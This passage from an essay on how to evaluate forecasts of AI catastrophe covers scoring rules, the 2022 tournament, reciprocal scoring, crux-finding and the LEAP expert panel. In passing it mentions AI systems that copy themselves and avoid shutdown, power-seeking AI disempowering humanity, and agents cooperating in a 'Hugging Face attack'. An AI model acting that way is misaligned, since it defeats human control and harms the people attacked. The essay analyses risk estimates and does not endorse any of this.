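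F is clearly the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor find that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier rule, for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score. They conclude that nobody could detect G's fault in practice.

The calculation has two ingredients, F's average lead per question and the amount of luck in the scores. The lead is tiny because F and G differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%. On those questions F leads by an average of 0.0025 under the logarithmic rule, which comes to 0.000025 when spread over all questions. If luck follows a normal distribution, the number needed is:

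questions needed = 1.645² × variance of the difference in scores / (average lead)²

The factor of 1.645 comes from the 95% requirement. Narayanan and Kapoor use a variance of about 0.1, and nearly all of it comes from questions where G's forecasts have no flaw. One forecaster may simply have had more of the 70% events happen. Detecting F's lead despite that noise takes hundreds of millions of questions.

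Now suppose that F and G answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do. They give identical forecasts and receive identical scores on 99% of them, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the difference between their scores. The lead stays the same, but the variance of the difference falls to 0.000025.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average lead per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
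| Questions needed if F and G answer different ones | 430 million | 2.4 trillion |
| Questions needed if F and G answer the same ones | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Rare-event questions among those | 1,100 | 800 |
| Rare events that happen | 5 or 6 | 4 |

The figure of a hundred million therefore came mostly from comparing people on different questions. The other 99% of the shared questions contribute nothing either, so a tournament could drop them and ask only about 1,000 rare events. The normal approximation is rough when only five or six of those events happen. A more exact calculation gives F a 93% chance of leading instead of 95%.

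It is even possible to detect G's error without F's forecasts. G gave a probability of 1% on each of those 1,100 questions, so the expected number of events is 11. If only five happen, G's forecasts look too high, because the chance of five or fewer would be less than 4% if they were right.

Larger errors are easier to find. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. If about 300 such forecasts in a row passed without an event, the record would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

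### What survives of the argument

Most forecasters have answered far fewer than the thousand resolved rare-event questions this test needs, and the number needed grows as the events get rarer. If G's floor were 0.1%, the test would need about 11,000 such questions, and five or six of the events would again happen. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves more generally that, for some pairs of forecasts, testers must see the same number of rare events however rare they are, so the waiting time grows in proportion to their rarity. Testers cannot wait for existential catastrophes in this way, because none can be allowed to happen.

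The same paper examines forecasts of how large the worst financial losses will be. It finds that, without further assumptions, data can show that the less cautious of two forecasters is worse but never that they are better, because a loss bigger than any seen so far is always possible. Someone who gives a low estimate of an extreme risk is in a similar position, since a good record so far doesn't rule out one ruinous mistake.

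According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution of a quantity, such as rainfall, from a forecast that is wrong about its extremes. This is because mixing a tiny share of an absurd forecast into a correct one hardly changes the expected score. But *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) argues that the same trick works for ordinary values, and that no score can assess a region without data. On that view, a better scoring rule would not solve the problem.

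*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before looking at the observations, whether the expected amount of data could separate the competing forecasts. Its simulations use up to 20,000 forecasts with a true probability of one in 1,000 each, which would produce about 20 earthquakes. A question with only one observable outcome fails this check for any two low forecasts.

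Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to a very different kind, and more questions would not solve this problem. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because the two kinds of forecast are so different. Similarly, a forecaster could answer 1,000 questions about earthquakes, loan defaults and plane crashes without showing whether they can forecast risks from AI.

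They also think that scoring pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for a forecast of zero is unlimited if the event happens, so forecasters who are unsure should choose the higher end of their range. But someone who thinks that 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be the right figure has a credence of about 0.5%, the average of the two, whatever the scoring rule. The higher figure accounts for nearly all of that average because it is so much larger, so its influence is not a distortion.

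### The tournament of 2022

The most thorough attempt to collect such forecasts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, or superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate short-term forecasts in earlier tournaments. The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement would produce an agreed estimate.

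Participants revised their forecasts and written reasons over four stages, with the help of a team. The organisers paid prizes for accuracy on short-term questions and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions that would take decades to resolve, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. A permanent collapse that left more survivors than that would usually count as an existential catastrophe, but it would not count as extinction here.

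Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

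Survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about whose estimate is right. Its probability is 97% if the experts are right and 99.62% if the superforecasters are, a likelihood ratio of 1.03. Someone who initially thought both estimates equally likely to be right would end up giving the superforecasters' estimate a 50.7% chance. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that the participants understood this and had little reason to adjust their answers to get a better score.

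Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still did not want to change their answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less puzzling if they were trying to confirm what they already believed and did not fear being embarrassed by the result. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, when they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

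Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread over too many questions. He met no expert who knew much about machine learning, and many superforecasters thought the recent progress was another round of hype. In comments on the institute's announcement, others recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, or debating with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

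The samples may also explain part of the gap. According to the same comments, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% estimate therefore comes from a particular set of experts who were willing to spend months on the subject.

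The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of who answers it. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller among participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view, though nobody had tested this.

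### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models, and to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

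| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But language models improved at all these tasks for much the same reasons, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence that is perhaps 3 times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

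The experts had no such advantage on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which was right for AI and wrong for climate technology. Knowledge of the field may partly explain their better forecasts on AI, but enthusiasm for their own subjects would have produced the same pattern.

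The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

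The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that predicts no change will have an excellent record on wars and pandemics until one occurs, and it does not indicate when that will be.

The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risks. For every long-term risk it examined, the correlation with short-term accuracy was close to zero. This is weak support for either side, because thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, and an imprecise measure pulls a correlation towards zero even where a real connection exists. Still, nobody can cite these results to show that accurate forecasters are more or less worried than the others. One commenter on the announcement noted that several forecasters with outstanding records elsewhere, including the Samotsvety team, give higher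 estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster does, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that friendships within the field might explain the difference.

AI forecasters are another example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that an AI model matched superforecasters' accuracy on the institute's test in July 2026. The institute then asked four leading models for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, again meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Their median was 12.3%, almost six times the superforecasters' figure from 2022. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models had four more years of news than the superforecasters, which may explain part of the difference from 2022 but not the models' disagreement with one another. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*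 that researchers still have to learn how quickly this skill declines on less traditional kinds of question.

### Todd's review of AI forecasts

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd calculates that anyone who took the events these leaders expected in six months and allowed six to 18 months for them would have done well.

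Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. The largest error was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

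These errors are also less independent than they look. Todd traces many of his own to one uncertainty in early 2025, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so a set of forecasts all turned out too low. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect by now on economic growth or employment, which matter a great deal to society.

Other reviews give a more mixed picture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey of forecasts for five benchmarks. The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two, including FrontierMath, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. Whether a claim about "almost everyone" holds therefore depends on which forecasters were asked and when.

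Some forecasters overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI advances from coding assistants to superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It can be both too fast and among the most accurate because most other forecasts underestimated progress by more.

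### Whether errors about progress count against a risk estimate

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) argues that track records should affect whose estimates people trust. Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, says that if AI progress keeps surprising someone, people should be slower to trust that person's claim that AI is all hype. A forecaster who is repeatedly wrong in the same direction probably has a poor model of how the technology develops, and relies on that model to estimate its dangers.

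The opposing view is that forecasting the pace of AI progress and forecasting its dangers are different skills. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record on AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting further milestones, but they deny that anyone has shown skill at forecasting extinction. A person can predict exactly how well AI will do at mathematics and have no idea whether it will act against its developers. Company leaders were nearly right about the pace of progress, but few people would therefore accept whatever they say about the safety of their products.

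Splitting the estimate in two shows how far each answer goes:

risk by 2100 = chance of sufficiently powerful AI by then × chance that it causes extinction

Suppose a forecaster's 0.4% is the product of a 40% chance of such AI and a 1% chance that it kills everyone. If recent progress raises the first figure to 90%, the estimate should rise to 0.9%. Correcting the first figure can multiply this estimate by at most 2.5, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

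The tournament's organisers asked something similar in a later survey, which told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully and cheaply replace human labour) arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled, so their original figure was low partly because they expected slow progress. But the experts' estimate was still six times as high as theirs, down from nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do once it existed.

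The organisers also compared the participants who were most and least worried about AI, and found that they agreed surprisingly often on 45 shorter-term questions. Where the two camps gave similar forecasts and AI progressed faster than they expected, they were similarly wrong, so their errors do not show which camp to trust. The errors count only against individuals who were more surprised than their opponents.

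But the two factors are not fully separate, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research and so could raise the second factor as well as the first. The AI models' forecasts in the institute's 2026 exercise seem to reflect this. When each model assumed that AI would improve more than it had expected over the next six months, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Human experts' estimates have not obviously risen, despite four years of unexpectedly fast progress. A panel that the institute questioned in May and June 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, compared with 12% for the experts of 2022. The panels had different members and slightly different questions, so the lower figure need not mean that anyone became less worried.

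Hickman's argument is therefore strongest against people whose low estimates depended on AI remaining weak. They should estimate the risk again, and if they keep the old number, they should be able to say what replaced the failed premise. The argument is much weaker against someone who expected rapid progress and thinks powerful AI will be manageable. To judge that person, one would need a record of forecasts about how AI systems behave and how well people control them. People who worry about AI have been surprised on these questions too, as Cotra was by how many agents cooperated in the Hugging Face attack.

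## What forecasters can do before any outcome is known

A record of forecasts about how AI systems behave will take years to build. In the meantime, forecasters can try to predict each other, look for questions that would divide the two camps sooner, split an estimate into parts, or answer the same questions repeatedly. None of these methods compares a forecast with the event, so each can go wrong without anyone noticing.

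### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that nobody will grade. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to give them one:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into teams that cannot communicate.
2. Ask both teams the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years.
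3. Pay each forecaster more the closer their answer is to the other team's median.

A forecaster who believes that the other team is skilled and diligent should expect its median to be near the truth, so the best way to predict the median is to work out the truth. But rewarding agreement doesn't by itself lead forecasters to do that work. Suppose that Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if all three give the same answer to the pandemic question. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, none of them could gain by being the only one to change their answer. The lazy answers stop winning the prize only if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and believe that careful work would lead all three to the same number.

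The incentive can also be written as a formula. Each forecaster chooses a forecast f to keep this loss as small as possible:

loss = α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)² + cost of effort

Here θ is the true answer, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. The best forecast is a weighted average:

f = (α × own estimate of θ + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

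If everyone's information is unbiased, forecasters should expect the others' estimates to match their own on average, so they can report honestly without reducing their chance of winning the prize. If a forecaster expects the others to be biased, the prize rewards copying the bias. Someone who thinks a risk is 1%, expects the others to say 3%, and gives winning the prize four times as much weight as telling the truth should report 2.6%.

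In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tried the method on 1,284 members of the public. They answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. One randomly chosen group competed for $100 prizes under the Brier rule. Another competed for the same prizes by predicting superforecasters' answers, and a third could win $100 only in a lottery. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, where zero is the lottery group's mean and lower is better.

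| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring produced about 95% of the improvement that Brier scoring did on the central forecast, and about two-thirds of it on the whole range. This is good evidence that the prize makes people try harder. However, the participants had to predict superforecasters who were competing to predict real events, while on a question about extinction both teams would be predicting only each other.

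A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters spent two weeks estimating how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as their low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to their favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

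The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which people could check. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000, which was within their range. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Two teams that read the same news and epidemiological models can agree closely and both be wrong.

### Effort, anchors and shared mistakes

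In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor question two assumptions behind the method. One is that more effort brings forecasters nearer the truth. This was reasonable for COVID-19, because forecasters could study daily death counts and earlier epidemics. On extinction from AI, extra hours may only give them a better idea of what other people think. In the best available test, a later project, two groups spent dozens of hours per person on AI risk and still finished with estimates more than 150 times apart, so at least one group must have been far from the truth.

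The other assumption is that forecasters have no easier way to predict each other. They have had one since the organisers of the 2022 tournament published its medians. If everyone has read that superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, a participant who wants the prize can answer 0.4% without estimating the risk. Keeping teams apart does not prevent this when they have read the same report. Organisers could measure the effect by showing one team the superforecasters' figure, another the experts' 3% and a third no figure.

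Later estimates differ from the tournament's. The 5% that experts gave for an AI catastrophe in 2026 lies between the figures of the tournament's two groups. This is only weak evidence against anchoring, because someone who had seen both published figures might well choose a number between them.

Reciprocal scoring can also penalise people who know more than their colleagues. Karger and colleagues reply that if each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. With teams of 12, as in their COVID-19 study, the chance is 28%. In an anonymous survey after that study, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that their reported forecasts had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, though usually not by much.

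Reciprocal scoring also cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes, such as the underestimates of AI progress that Todd found. The median superforecaster gave 2.3% on the tournament's question about Olympiad gold. If the organisers had used reciprocal scoring for that question, a participant who said 50% would have lost to one who said 2%.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using reciprocal scoring more widely, including to judge which questions are informative and which explanations are insightful. They accept that the gains in knowledge may be modest and reach only one to five years ahead. The method seems most useful for comparing policies over such periods, when forecasters can find evidence but have no published answer to copy.

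### Cruxes in the dispute about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the project that produced so little agreement despite the effort involved. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this search for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of a larger claim. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read each other's arguments, debated online and proposed questions that would mostly resolve by 2030.

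The institute defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate for 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The debate may not have caused even this much movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had given AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

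One of the best cruxes was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. An incident like the Hugging Face attack is relevant to this question but doesn't answer it, because agents that can break into servers may still be unable to survive a determined attempt to switch them off.

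In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger, the institute's research director, says another crux for the concerned group is whether major powers will declare war on each other and fight for at least a year. Such a war might lead governments to race to build more powerful AI. The concerned group also cared about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. The economic effects of AI, though often discussed, were not a strong crux.

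Both groups expected to learn a great deal from whether their peers changed their minds. That may be sensible, since well-informed peers would presumably have a reason. But if forecasters all wait for each other, their estimates can stay the same long after the evidence has changed.

### How much one answer is worth

A forecaster can put a value on a question by making a conditional forecast, which gives an estimate for each possible answer. The institute gives one example for a concerned participant and another for a sceptic, using different questions that each have a 20% chance of the answer "yes".

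| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Estimate if the answer is yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if the answer is no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Expected log score now | −0.562 | −0.056 |
| Expected log score once the answer is known | −0.533 | −0.051 |
| Value compared with a perfect oracle | 5.2% | 9.3% |

The later estimates have to average out to the present one, as in the two-way test of evidence. For the concerned participant they do, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. The next step is to calculate how well this person expects to score on the larger question:

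0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562

The same formula gives −0.232 for an estimate of 6.2% and −0.608 for 29.7%. The average of these scores, weighted by the chances of the two answers, is −0.533, so learning the answer improves the expected score by 0.029. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would improve it by 0.562, so the question provides about 5% of the oracle's improvement. At least half the participants in each group had a question that provided 5–10% or more.

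A question can matter to both sides and still do little to bring their forecasts together. If both sides give "yes" the same probability, they should expect the gap between their forecasts to be the same on average after the question is answered, unless one answer would reverse which side's forecast is higher. For the gap to narrow on average, they have to disagree about how likely "yes" is as well as about how much the answer matters.

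Karger reports that the sceptics gave the METR finding about a 1% chance and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose the concerned group gives the finding a 60% chance, and that its risk estimate of 25% would rise to 27% with the finding and fall to 22% without it. The gap between the two groups' estimates is now 24.9 percentage points. If the sceptics are right about how likely the finding is, the expected gap falls to 22 points. If the concerned group is right, it falls only to 24.4. Even a tenfold rise would leave the sceptics' estimate far below the concerned group's.

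These calculations depend on people correctly predicting their own reactions. A sceptic who promises to take a METR finding seriously may find flaws in the test once the result arrives. The values of several cruxes also cannot simply be added up, because one alarming discovery would probably make others more likely, and the institute did not measure these links.

Much of the disagreement was about dates too distant for a question resolving in 2030 to settle. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Severe outcomes included extinction,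 a halving of the population and very low well-being. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as causal claims. Governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is getting worse, so a forecaster could expect more deaths in a year with a mask mandate and still think that mandates save lives. To avoid this confusion, Karger and colleagues told participants to imagine that the government introduced the policy immediately and that nothing else changed. Alexander reports that the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study whether AI forecasters can make this distinction. Unlike in a real war, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

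### Splitting a risk into premises

When two people disagree about an overall probability, splitting it into steps can show which steps they disagree on. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for the risk that AI systems seek power against people's wishes and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review his argument and give their own probabilities. The probability of each premise in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

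| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently capable, goal-directed AI becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
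| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a combined probability of 42% to his 21%. They put the combined probability of the last three at 0.5%, while he put it at 25%. The two sides therefore need evidence about whether people could contain a system that had already begun to cause serious harm, and have little to gain from arguing about whether powerful AI is coming. Reading the reviews did not change Carlsmith's mind much, partly because he had already allowed for many thoughtful people putting the risk lower than he did.

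Multiplication magnifies errors. If each of six figures is too high by a factor of 1.5, the product is too high by a factor of 11. If the errors are that size but independent and equally likely to go either way, many cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. But the same person chooses all six figures, and an optimist or a pessimist is likely to err in the same direction throughout.

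Multiplying a group's average forecasts can also understate its overall estimate. The superforecasters' figures for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their stated probability that all six were true was 1%. Both can be correct summaries of the same group. Suppose one reviewer gives each of two premises 50% and another gives each 10%. Their probabilities that both premises are true are 25% and 1%, which average 13%. But their average for each premise is 30%, and multiplying those averages gives only 9%. People who are pessimistic about one premise are often pessimistic about the next, and multiplying the averages ignores this correlation.

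The most serious mistake is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail. If control is hard, each safeguard fails with probability 80%. If it is easy, each fails with probability 20%. Each safeguard taken alone has a 50% chance of failing, so someone who multiplied these figures would put the chance of catastrophe at 6%. The correct answer is:

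0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 20.6%

The first failure is a sign that control is hard, which makes the next failure more likely. A forecaster who takes this into account gives the four steps probabilities of 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%. This is hard to do by intuition, because the forecaster has to imagine a world where several unlikely things have already gone wrong and then ask what else would be true there. Critics call neglecting this adjustment the "multiple stage fallacy", and Good Judgment asked the superforecasters about it in its survey.

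A chain of premises also covers only one route. Carlsmith's total, for example, leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon. Listing more routes can bias the total upward. A forecaster who never gives a probability below 1% and thinks of ten unlikely routes will arrive at a total of about 10%, however small the real risks are.

The result also depends on how the AI is defined. In the same exercise, the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that AI of the kind in Carlsmith's first premise would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. If artificial general intelligence did arrive by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the 40% by the 6% gives 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six premises, though over a period 130 years longer. Splitting an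 estimate is a good way to find disagreements and contradictions, but the product should not replace a direct judgement of the whole, and a forecaster whose two figures differ by a factor of five has to work out why.

### Returning to the same experts

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years, to avoid mistaking a change in the sample for a change in opinion. Its ninth wave of forecasts ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

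The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median expert estimate of 62% that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the first such event would happen by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2035, if one happened at all. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

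The superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction even though they did not believe AI was harmless. Some panel members thought that a smaller disaster would warn governments and lead them to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. On that view, moderate harm can be likely while catastrophe remains unlikely.

The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, using essentially the tournament's definition. The scenarios in the table describe AI in 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The last column comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the experts' answers when they were given no scenario.

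| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The estimate is about five times as high with rapid progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Speed may not explain all of the difference, because a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as having weaker regulation.

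These medians leave out a good deal of doubt. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that across all the panel's questions, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the two halves add as variances usually do, a range that covered both would be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own range.

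Other panels can give a very different impression. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged that 18 of them had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If they all happened together or not at all, it could be as low as 10%. The institute's panel gave only about a 16% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031, so the two panels probably had different ideas of what counts as catastrophic.

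Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts will soon show how well it understands the present. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow, or $31 billion if it was rapid. Experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

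An earlier forecast has turned out too cautious. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year, and AI solved one within a year. Alexander notes that forecasters in the summer of 2026 still gave only a 5% chance of it happening that year.

A panel survey can detect changes of mind only if it repeats its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth wave as the first to return to an earlier question, about AI's impact on society by 2040. The tenth wave ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, so it also closed just before the attack on Hugging Face peaked. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*,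 that wave covered benefits such as longer lives and faster economic growth, and did not repeat the questions about catastrophe. We therefore can't learn from either wave whether the incident changed the experts' estimates.

In September, the institute's AI forecasters gave a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. The experts had given 0.3% and 2% in early summer. These estimates came from different forecasters, so the difference should not be read as a rise caused by the incident. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the AI models repeat their forecasts every week, so they may show how estimates respond to the next incident. The institute will still have to separate the effect of news from the effect of replacing one model with another.

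Readers also have to check what a panel was asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* incorrectly presented a question that asked panel members to predict other people's views, and the institute corrected it after a blogger called titotal explained the error. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to choose a scenario has not given that scenario a 25% chance of happening, and may think that quarter of the panel is wrong.

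### What one forecaster can write down

A person working alone can borrow something from each of these methods. The most useful step is to record, before the news arrives, which events would raise or lower the estimate and by how much. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 4%. The entries might look like this:

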